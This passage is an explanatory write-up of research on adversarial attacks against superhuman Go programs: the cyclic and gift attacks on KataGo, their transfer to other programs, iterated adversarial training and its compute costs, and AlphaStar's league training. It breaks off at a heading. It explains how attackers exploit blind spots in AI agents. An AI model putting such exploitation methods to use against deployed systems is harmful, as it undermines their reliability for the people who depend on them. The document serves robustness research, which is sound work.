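Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. *Human games*, the project's record of these matches, lists his wins by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary and by 253.5 and 314.5 points against the passing one. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

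Wang and colleagues point out a flaw in the test. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, but people don't play like KataGo, so the adversary might have done better with a good model of its human opponents. The researchers doubt that it would have won many more games, because its attacks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

These results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and even beginners can beat the adversary. If the adversary had won by playing better Go, it should have beaten the beginners easily. Some theorists expected such cycles to fade as players get stronger, but this one includes a player far above human level.

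The adversary's other results fit this reading. When its trap fails, it has no other strategy. *Cyclic attack*, a selection of its games, includes wins by more than 100 points and losses by up to 282.5. Giving it more than 600 visits per move did not improve its results, although more search makes a normal Go program stronger. Late in its training, the passing adversary was so specialised that it won nearly every game against the newest KataGo network but only about 22% against an older, weaker one.

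People can also carry out the cyclic attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on KGS, and beat it again after giving it nine free stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine cannot search thousands of positions per move, so the attack depends on the plan rather than on calculation. The plan also beat some other Go programs.

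### Is it surprising that a Go program has flaws?

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and nobody can play it perfectly. Every program must therefore lose to some strategy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Specialists in multi-agent systems, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, made the related objection that the attack revealed nothing new, because textbooks already cover how simple self-play can produce exploitable agents.

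The computing power needed to find a flaw, and the kind of flaw it is, matter more than whether a flaw exists. With enough computing power, anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program or by searching more deeply, but that would show only that KataGo is imperfect. Wang and colleagues therefore judged the attack by its training and search compute as well as its win rate, and looked for a cycle in which the adversary loses to players that KataGo beats. The cyclic adversary meets both criteria. It needed a seventh of KataGo's training compute, and it beat KataGo at 4,096 visits with about a seventh of the search.

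The mistakes are also much worse than theory requires. An imperfect program's flaws could all have been small, worth a point or two and exploitable only by a near-perfect opponent. Instead, KataGo turns a winning position into a 100-point loss against a plan that beginners can defeat. Textbook theory didn't predict this, and most of the machine-learning experts the researchers consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail.

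In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind independently reached a similar result. They trained an agent to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, and it also used the victim's network in its search. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Estimates of that victim's strength range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than any human. KataGo is the clearer case, and it shows that a victim does not have to be weak, which the results with humanoid robots left in doubt.

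The argument that the attack needed little computing has a weakness. A seventh of the computing used to train KataGo is still a lot, and the attacker could play a million games against an opponent that never adapted. A human champion would notice the trick after a few losses and change their play. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagined an attacker who queries a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, and called it borderline whether that would count as beating Carlsen.

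The match was therefore an unfair comparison of skill between people and programs, but a realistic test of a program that its developers release and leave unchanged. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness, so it was hard to find by ordinary play. But once a search had found it, people could use the attack without searching again until KataGo's developers changed its training, which they began to do in December 2022.

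## Why do separately trained Go programs have the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues developed the cyclic attack entirely against KataGo. To test whether it would transfer, they ran the adversary without further training against two other open-source Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF used 80,000. With these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so they probably play better than any human.

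The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). The difference could easily be chance. Both rates are low, but ordinary Go skill can't explain the wins, because the adversary loses to beginners and even the best professionals almost never beat these programs.

People did much better with the same plan. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and *Human games* records six wins in nine games against it at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues report that people have also used the attack successfully against ELF, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy, another Chinese program, to the list.

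### Why people did better than the adversary

The adversary's search predicts the replies KataGo would make. Leela Zero and ELF often reply differently, so the adversary often plans for moves they don't play. It makes similar mistakes even against KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, and in all of them it had set up a loop or a near-loop. In four it missed a chance to capture the loop, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the loop undefended.

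A person who understands the plan can adjust when the program does something unexpected. Pelrine also held enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This takes ordinary Go skill, which the adversary lacks.

The adversary's win rate therefore measures how well one finely tuned way of playing carries over to a new opponent. The human results are better evidence of whether a program has the weakness at all, because a human attacker can adapt to the program. They are less useful for estimating how often an attack would succeed, because nine games is a small sample, Pelrine is an expert, and the reports of other people's wins don't include the number of failed attempts.

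A more direct test is to show a program a loop and see how it judges the position. David Wu, KataGo's creator, did this with ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years before the attack. Wu recalls in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, that both programs had great trouble with such loops.

### Attacks that fail on other versions of KataGo

Go programs don't share all their weaknesses, since an attack that works on one version of KataGo often fails on others. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary throughout its training against an early version, a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the newest version. At first, the adversary beat the early version but failed against the two later ones. By the end, it beat both later versions but did poorly against the early one.

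Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions of KataGo have unique vulnerabilities, but their study of the games suggests that the versions may differ more in habits than in judgement. Partway through its training, the adversary won by trapping a large group among many single stones that KataGo could have captured. The early version of KataGo often did capture them, even when other moves were worth more, and this happened to save the group, though the program probably hadn't detected the danger. Wang and colleagues compare it to human beginners, who make many unnecessary defensive moves because they can't tell when a defence is needed.

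A later attack gives the same impression. It gets a newer version of KataGo to give away two stones at a disastrous moment. Tseng and colleagues found that this attack won no games against a 2022 version, even when that version used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attacker's games.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a program lacks the blind spot, because two programs may misjudge the same positions while only one plays in a way that lets an opponent reach them.

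### Do convolutional networks cause the problem?

All the programs named so far use convolutional networks, or probably do in the case of FineArt and Golaxy, whose developers have not published their code. In each layer of such a network, a point on the board receives information only from nearby points, so information about the far end of a large group has to travel through many layers.

Wu suggests that such networks learn to judge a group by working along it in every direction and adding up its liberties. This gives the right total if every branch of the group ends, but in a loop the count can go round again and include the same liberties more than once. If a loop has four liberties left and the network counts each one three times, it gets a total of twelve and judges the group safe. Threatened loops are so rare that training puts little pressure on the network to find a better method.

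Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside KataGo. They compared the network's internal activity on a position with a loop and on the same position with one stone changed to break the loop. The network's 26th layer has 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. A few of these channels changed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. This is consistent with the network treating loops differently, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice.

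If convolution is the cause, a network without it should judge loops correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network first designed for images. The network divides the board into squares of two by two points, and every square can exchange information with every other square in a single layer. They trained it only on games it played against itself. By their estimate, it plays at the level of the top humans with 32,768 visits and slightly above them with 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals.

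The program still had the weakness. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new program, and it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, even though the program was searching 128 times as many positions per move. Pelrine also beat the program by hand, and found this easier than attacking newer versions of KataGo.

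The 78% is good evidence that the weakness exists, but finding it took a lot of computing. Retraining the adversary took an estimated 409 V100-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer program itself, and that doesn't include the computing used to train the original adversary.

The transformer's weakness doesn't seem to come from having too few layers (16) to follow a large loop. If it did, the program should have done better on small boards, where loops are shorter, but it remained highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board. Tseng and colleagues also constructed a position on an 11×11 board in which Black wins, and at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer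 would solve the problem.

For comparison, they trained a small convolutional program from scratch with the same settings. The adversary retrained against the transformer also beat this program, so the weakness it exploited was not peculiar to transformers. In both programs, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the programs became stronger.

The type of network may still make some difference. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a network combining convolutional and transformer layers judged circular groups better than a convolutional network did, though Tseng and colleagues note that it still misjudged some of them. Convolution may therefore make the weakness worse, but programs that don't use convolution can have it too.

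### Did the programs learn from the same games?

The versions of KataGo share training games, because every network in its public training run, whatever its size, learns from one pool of self-play games. Leela Zero and ELF came from separate projects, and Wu describes them as independently trained, but the transfer tests did not check whether those two had any training games in common. Sai and Leela Zero share a developer, so they may not be fully independent either. Too little is public about FineArt and Golaxy to tell whether they were trained independently. The transformer program is the clearest case of independent training, because all its training games were its own.

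| Program facing the original adversary | Training games in common with the adversary's victim | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger KataGo network | Yes, the same pool | 200 | 100% (50 games) |
| Leela Zero | None known | Up to 40,000 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | None known | 80,000 | 3.5% |
| Vision transformer | None | 512 | 2.5% |

Shared training games may help an attack work unchanged on another program. The larger KataGo network lost every game, while the transformer, with only slightly more search, lost very few. But the larger network probably plays more like the KataGo version that the adversary's search uses for its predictions, and this alone could explain much of the gap. A low rate in the last column doesn't mean a program is safe, as the retrained adversary's 78% win rate shows.

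Tseng and colleagues' transformer may also have picked up its vulnerability to the cyclic attack from games played by earlier networks. They began with a small network and twice replaced it with a larger one. Each new network started from random weights and first learned from games that its smaller predecessors had played. Its vulnerability was low at the start but rose quickly during this stage, before it had played any games of its own. But the first network had developed the same weakness without any predecessor, so the larger ones might have developed it independently too.

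Go is clearer evidence that similar design and training produce the same weakness than that weaknesses pass from one agent to another. The transformer program and KataGo learned from different games and have different types of network, yet both misjudge loops of stones. They still both learn by self-play and use the same kind of search, and the transformer program kept KataGo's input features and output layers.

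A second weakness also reappeared without shared games. The "flying dagger" is a complicated corner opening that earlier Go programs were known to play badly. KataGo's developers corrected this by starting some self-play games from positions in the sequence. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, so their transformer trained without them. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page about the program, the professional Ryan Li used the flying dagger to take an early lead and won. Li agreed to avoid it in a rematch, and the program won.

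This is only one game. The flying dagger is also hard for people, so its difficulty could explain why several programs get it wrong. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for loops, which human novices can learn to defend.

### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely remaining cause. An agent trained by self-play faces an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way, which may discourage it from exploring. It could then settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on groups that form loops.

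The mistake can also go uncorrected because both players use the same network. If it wrongly rates a threatened loop as safe, the opponent doesn't attack it, and the loop's survival seems to confirm the rating.

The argument for this explanation is mainly by elimination. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as a necessary cause, but every program that they and Wang and colleagues attacked had learned by self-play, so they had no programs trained another way for comparison. The programs also all play Go, and threatened loops are rare even in games between people. Wu notes in the forum thread that professional games contain too few natural examples to train on easily. More varied opponents would therefore not be enough if they all played normal, sensible Go. At least some would need a reason to build loops and attack them.

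### Is it a problem with deep learning in general?

Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. A neural network tends to learn a rule that works on most of its training examples but may fail on unusual ones, whichever opponents it trained against. Image classifiers and language models don't usually learn by playing against themselves, yet they also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

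The network that combines convolutional and transformer layers does not clearly support this view. According to Tseng and colleagues, it learned from recorded games instead of self-play and still misjudged some loops. But some of those games came from convolutional Go programs, so the weakness could have come from self-play indirectly, through the data.

On its own, this explanation is also too general, because it predicts that any network will have some blind spots but not that so many Go programs will share this one. The rarity of loops helps explain that, as does the fact that a simpler rule works almost everywhere else. But lack of practice is probably not the only cause. When KataGo's developers added loops to its training, it learned to beat the original adversary but still lost many games to retrained adversaries.

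Self-play and deep learning could easily both contribute. Self-play may not produce opponents that attack loops, and the network may then learn a rule that doesn't account for loops. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a strong Go program trained against a varied population of opponents instead of only against itself. Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest that such training might produce more robust programs, but neither group tried it.

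A fair test would compare this program with one that had the same network and a similar playing strength but had learned by ordinary self-play. Each would need its own newly trained adversary, because a vulnerable program can look almost safe against an old one. If 19×19 takes too much compute, Tseng and colleagues recommend a board of at least 13×13, since the cyclic attack mostly fails on smaller ones. If the population-trained program proved much harder to beat, self-play would be the more likely cause. If both programs lost about as easily to similar attacks, the network or the rarity of loops would be more likely, unless the population had never included an opponent that attacked loops.

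## Does training a Go program against its attackers make it safe?

The obvious remedy for a known attack is to add it to the program's training, which is called adversarial training. KataGo's developers started doing this in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later tested the result and tried a more intensive version of their own.

They judged robustness in three ways. A robust program should not lose through mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid. Training an attacker that beats it should take a lot of computing, and more search should quickly correct its remaining mistakes. The computing needed to win half the games against a program is never more than its own training took, because repeating that training produces an exact copy.

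### Starting games from threatened loops

KataGo's developers wrote a set of positions based on the cyclic attack and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. Go players online then found other kinds of threatened loops, and the developers added these too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played both sides in these games, so it wasn't playing against the attacker itself.

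Training KataGo against the original attacker worked against that attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it, whereas the 2022 network had lost every such game. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the May 2023 network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much adversarial training.

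| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
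| May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attacker's share is 10% here instead of 14%. The attackers trained for different lengths of time and in different ways, so the rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't show that KataGo became easier to beat.

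### The gift attack

To encourage a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues went back to an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to capture loops. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it found a new attack.

In Go, a group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The attacker prepares a group that lacks a second eye and would normally die. KataGo then needlessly places a stone beside one of its own, and the attacker captures both. KataGo can't immediately take one stone back because this would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the attacker uses the delay to secure a key point and save the whole group.

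*Adversarial policies in Go* follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which was harmless at that point. At move 344 the same mistake revived a large dead group, and at move 366 it happened again on the other side of the board. The attacker won by 10.5 points.

KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, so unfamiliarity with the rule can't explain the mistake. The gift would have gained nothing even without the rule.

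More search largely stops the gift attack, whose win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. The damage always comes a few moves after the gift, so KataGo can find it without searching far ahead. In a cyclic attack, the fatal mistake can come much earlier than the capture. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512. Tseng and colleagues suggest that, for the attack to work, KataGo has to search the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find the reply, and that a person can't control this balance precisely.

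### The loops come back

Tseng and colleagues developed the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 network from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network. They trained that attacker for another 1,098 V100-days, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out. The resulting attack used nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's adversarial training had stopped other versions from working. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to repeat this attack at 512 visits, and succeeded only after adding a second threat to distract KataGo from the loop.

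In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both new attackers to its training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network. They again started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network, and this time 293 V100-days of further training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, were enough. The new attacker made KataGo build a bigger, oblong loop. The attacker was still improving when they stopped training it.

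The larger loop also worked against the older December 2023 network. At 65,536 visits, the attack using it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the attacker trained specifically against that network. Pelrine repeated the attack on the third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. So the December network had looked harder to attack than it was, because the first attacker had learned a difficult version of the plan.

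### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers gave attacks only a tiny share of its training. Tseng and colleagues were willing to sacrifice some playing strength for robustness, so they tried a heavier dose, called iterated adversarial training. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. The defender continued its training, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
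2. The attacker continued its training against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its compute budget.

The training included self-play games to preserve the defender's skill at normal Go. In preliminary tests, too many attack games weakened that skill, and too few slowed the defender's progress against the attacker.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, though it rarely reached 100%. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. Its training data included games from every previous round, which probably helped, much as the full record of past play does in fictitious play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network but still far stronger than the best humans.

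The ninth attacker trained against this final defender, and no defender then trained against that attacker. The attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The ninth attacker also beat all the earlier defenders, even when they searched heavily. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done poorly against their defenders at 16 visits or more, so a developer who stopped after round 8 might have concluded that the defence had worked. Tseng and colleagues think these weaker attackers had got stuck during training, and they had also trained two of them only briefly.

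### Attackers from outside the series

A defender that beats the attackers it trained on may still lose to a new one, so Tseng and colleagues trained two test attackers against the final defender, without using any of the intermediate defenders. They named them "stall" and "atari", the Go term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next move.

| Attacker | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Share of the defender's compute |
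|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Early version of the original attacker, before it used loops | 81% | 4% | Just under 5% |
| Stall | Original cyclic attacker | 91% | 5% | 9% |
| Ninth in the series | Eighth attacker | – | 59% | 26% |

The atari attacker gets the defender to build a loop held together by "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a two-point gap, and if the opponent plays one point, playing the other still connects them. The attacker surrounds the loop, leaving many of its own stones open to capture, and then threatens to split a joint. The defender connects the joint, which fills the loop's last liberty, and loses the whole loop. The defender could have saved the loop by capturing one of the exposed stones.

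The stall attacker passes on its first few moves before setting up a loop. When the attacker plays Black, the defender could pass too and win immediately on White's bonus points, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this. With that setting off, the attack no longer works when the attacker plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training without the setting would have produced some other cyclic attack.

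The attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than their victims' 512, but they didn't need the extra search to win. With only 64 visits, the atari, stall and gift attackers still won between 55% and 91% of games against their respective victims.

The two test attackers' win rates fall quickly as the defender searches more, so the nine rounds gave some protection. But the defender is still not safe at 4,096 visits, where the ninth attacker wins most games. Extra search helps the defender less against that attacker than against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search.

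The test attackers are also not fully independent of the attackers in the series. They use the same learning method and the same small type of network, and both descend from the original attacker's training run. Other methods might find weaknesses that all of these attackers miss.

### Nine versions of one idea

All nine attackers in the series captured loops. Each one started from its predecessor, so it only had to adjust a plan that had recently worked. The second attacker built a very large group inside the loop. The fourth to sixth claimed territory first and then let the defender invade it, which cut off the inner group. The seventh and eighth built the inner group around kos, shapes in which the players can take single stones back and forth. The ninth ended with a small diamond of stones.

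These differences hardly matter to people. According to Tseng and colleagues, someone who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The usual defence is to capture the small group inside the loop before the attacker captures the loop. The attackers used in training had therefore all come to follow a single plan. The defender practised against variations on that plan and faced nothing like the gift attack in training.

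But the defender also kept losing to loops, which it had trained against, so the lack of variety doesn't fully explain its losses. It seems to have learned particular arrangements of stones rather than the general rule. More varied attackers might help with this too, if enough variety made the general rule easier to learn than a list of exceptions.

The atari attacker's result supports the same conclusion. Its training started from the same early version as the gift attacker's, which did not yet use loops, so it didn't inherit a finished cyclic attack. It still developed one, even though the defender had just completed nine rounds of training against such attacks.

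The training did carry over to some unfamiliar attacks. The uniform cyclic attacker, trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of games against the final defender. The ninth attacker, which had never trained against the December network, won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore seem to have protected more broadly against loops than KataGo's hand-written positions did. The final defender and the December network both come from KataGo's public training run, so shared training games may also help explain why the ninth attack transferred.

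### Why attacks cost more to find than to fix

Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 V100-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Most of the difference came from how long it took to find an attack. The attackers trained for 14 times as many steps as the defenders, and each step used about 1.3 times as much compute.

A defender already plays superhuman Go and faces a working attack from the start of its training, so it only has to learn a reply. An attacker begins each round against an opponent that has just learned to beat it. Like the original attacker, it therefore needs a curriculum, which here starts with a version of the defender that barely searches. In round 4, Tseng and colleagues first tried a different curriculum, and the attacker won only about 5% of games when it reached the new defender at 64 search visits. They estimate that starting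 at very low visits would have saved 420 V100 GPU-days.

Attackers can also spend training time on the wrong thing. The gift attacker learned to drag out games until they hit the move limit, and at one point 59% of its games ended this way. It stopped only after Tseng and colleagues scored such games as worse than an ordinary loss.

The exact ratio depends on the researchers' choices, including when to end each round. The attacker needed about 4 times as much training as the defender in round 1 and about 150 times as much in round 4. The defender's figure also leaves out the years of training that had already made KataGo strong.

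A developer who uses this method has to supply the compute for both sides, so a ratio of 18 to 1 does not mean that defenders have the advantage. An outsider needs only one attack that works. Including the original attacker, the defence took about 6,600 V100-days on top of the compute used to train the 2022 network. The atari attacker took 1,401 V100-days in total, about a fifth as much, and beat the defended network at 512 visits.

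Defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training against enough attacks might eventually cover the whole weakness. At the nine rounds' average, finding 100 attacks would take about 57,000 V100-days, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024, while learning to defend against them would take about 3,100. Both figures assume that later attacks would take as much compute to find and defend against as the first nine, which nobody has tested, but they show why Tseng and colleagues consider the search for attacks the bottleneck.

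Besides training against a population of opponents, they suggest looking for faster attack methods, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activity instead of searching for complete attacks. Another option is to keep updating the program while it is under attack, so the attacker no longer faces a fixed copy.

### KataGo since 2024

The most recent published measurements of KataGo's resistance to new attackers appear to be for the May 2024 network. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because testing them would have required extra engineering work.

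In summer 2026, KataGo released a network based on transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the network plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. These reported gains are encouraging for ordinary games, but they don't show how the network handles a deliberate attack. The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built was vulnerable to loops.

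A recent match doesn't settle the question either. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). But Shin received a two-stone handicap, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026).

Testing the current network properly would require a newly trained attacker.

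## What did training against a league of opponents achieve in StarCraft?

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. The game runs in real time, and players can see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they have to send scouts to see what the opponent is doing.

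Strategies in StarCraft beat one another in cycles. An early attack can defeat a player who puts everything into a bigger economy, a player who builds defences can stop the early attack, and the player with the bigger economy can later overrun the one who built defences. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the full paper on DeepMind's AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the program's Protoss agents alone. In each cycle, every agent won at least 70% of its games against the next.

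### Main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents at the same time for 44 days. Each of the three races had one main agent, which had to play well against everyone, and three exploiters. One was a main exploiter, which looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. The other two were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a possible opponent, and by the end the league held almost 900 copies.

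| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% of games against current main agents, 50% against all stored copies, 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus some older copies of them while it wins less than 20% of games | When it wins over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
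| League exploiter | All stored copies | When it wins over 70% of games against every stored copy, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance each time |

An exploiter with a single trick is useful as long as the main agent can't counter it, so it doesn't have to be a good player. DeepMind compares it to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing their flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. This specialisation also explains the cycles. Only about 200 of the 3 million involved main agents alone, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

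The resets are meant to keep the exploiters varied. In the Go experiments, each of the nine attackers continued training from the one before, and all nine captured loops. A reset exploiter is less likely to repeat the last plan that worked, but it has to become strong again within a limited number of training steps.

### Choosing the opponents that still win

Fictitious self-play would draw opponents equally from all stored copies. As the league grows, most of those games would be against opponents that the agent already beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours opponents that still win. The chance that an agent meets stored copy B is

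f(x_B) ÷ (sum of f(x_C) over all stored copies C),

where x_B is the agent's current win rate against B. The default rule is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, and a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents.

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against copy B, 50% against copy C and 20% against copy D. With p = 2, the copies' weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The agent's chance of meeting D is then 0.64 ÷ 0.90, or 71%.

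| Rule | Meets B | Meets C | Meets D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f(x) = 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| f(x) = (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f(x) = x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The rule matters most for rare but effective strategies. Suppose the agent always beats 99 of 100 stored copies and always loses to the last one, an exploiter. If each copy is equally likely to be chosen as the opponent, losing to the exploiter lowers the agent's average win rate by only one percentage point. Under the default rule, the other 99 copies have a weight of zero, so all of these games are against the exploiter until the agent learns to beat it.

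An agent learns little from opponents that are far too strong for it. The league therefore matched main exploiters and struggling main agents using the rule in the bottom row, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

### How much of the variety came from people?

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games by players in roughly the top 22%. This alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. The imitation agent then trained by trial and error, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In some games, the main agents also earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. The strategy specified the first 20 buildings and units to make, and what else should appear.

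Vinyals and colleagues used the human games to preserve strategies that are slow to learn. Their example is air units, which take a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps to use well.

The researchers tested each use of human data in a smaller experiment, with Protoss playing Protoss on a single map and only main agents in the league.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
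| Imitation only, with no further training | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Using human games during training as well as at the start added 520 points. In a similar experiment, including both kinds of exploiter added 284. AlphaStar is therefore weak evidence that a population of agents can produce enough variety by itself. DeepMind says that even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge. Human games also have gaps, which a league that starts from them may inherit.

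### What each part of the league added

Other experiments with the same map and match-up compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column below gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against its own past |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
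| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play and the final mix produced agents with almost equal Elo ratings, but the self-play agent typically lost more than half its games against at least one of its earlier versions. This loss of skill against older strategies is called forgetting. Training only against past versions mostly prevented forgetting but produced much weaker agents. Agents trained with the mix learned about as fast as self-play agents and forgot no more than agents trained only against past versions.

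Vinyals and colleagues then added the exploiters.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Researchers first measure how often each agent in league A beats each agent in league B. They then treat the choice of agent as a game, in which each side picks one of its agents, at random if it likes, and they find the equilibrium. The measure is A's expected win rate there:

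sum over all pairs of agents i in A and j in B of a(i) · b(j) · P(i beats j),

where a(i) and b(j) are the probabilities with which the two sides pick each agent at equilibrium.

For example, suppose league A has agents that play rock, paper and scissors, while league B has lost its scissors agents. At equilibrium, A plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, and B plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. Counting a draw as half a win, A scores 67%. If A had also lost its scissors agents, both leagues would score 50%, and the comparison would not reveal the weakness they share. The measure detects only weaknesses that some agent in the other league can exploit.

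It also rates the exploiters along with the main agents, so part of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from having more specialists to choose from, rather than from main agents that are harder to exploit. The Elo ratings measure the main agents separately, but the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, and only the third league had trained with opponents of that type.

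For a more independent test, the researchers picked 17 strategies by hand, including early flying units and the cannon rush, in which a player quickly builds defensive towers next to the opponent's base. They trained separate agents to play these strategies and kept those agents out of the league. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of them, so their skill carried over to opponents they had not trained against. The test can't cover strategies that nobody has thought of, such as a StarCraft equivalent of the cyclic attack in Go.

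### Results against human players

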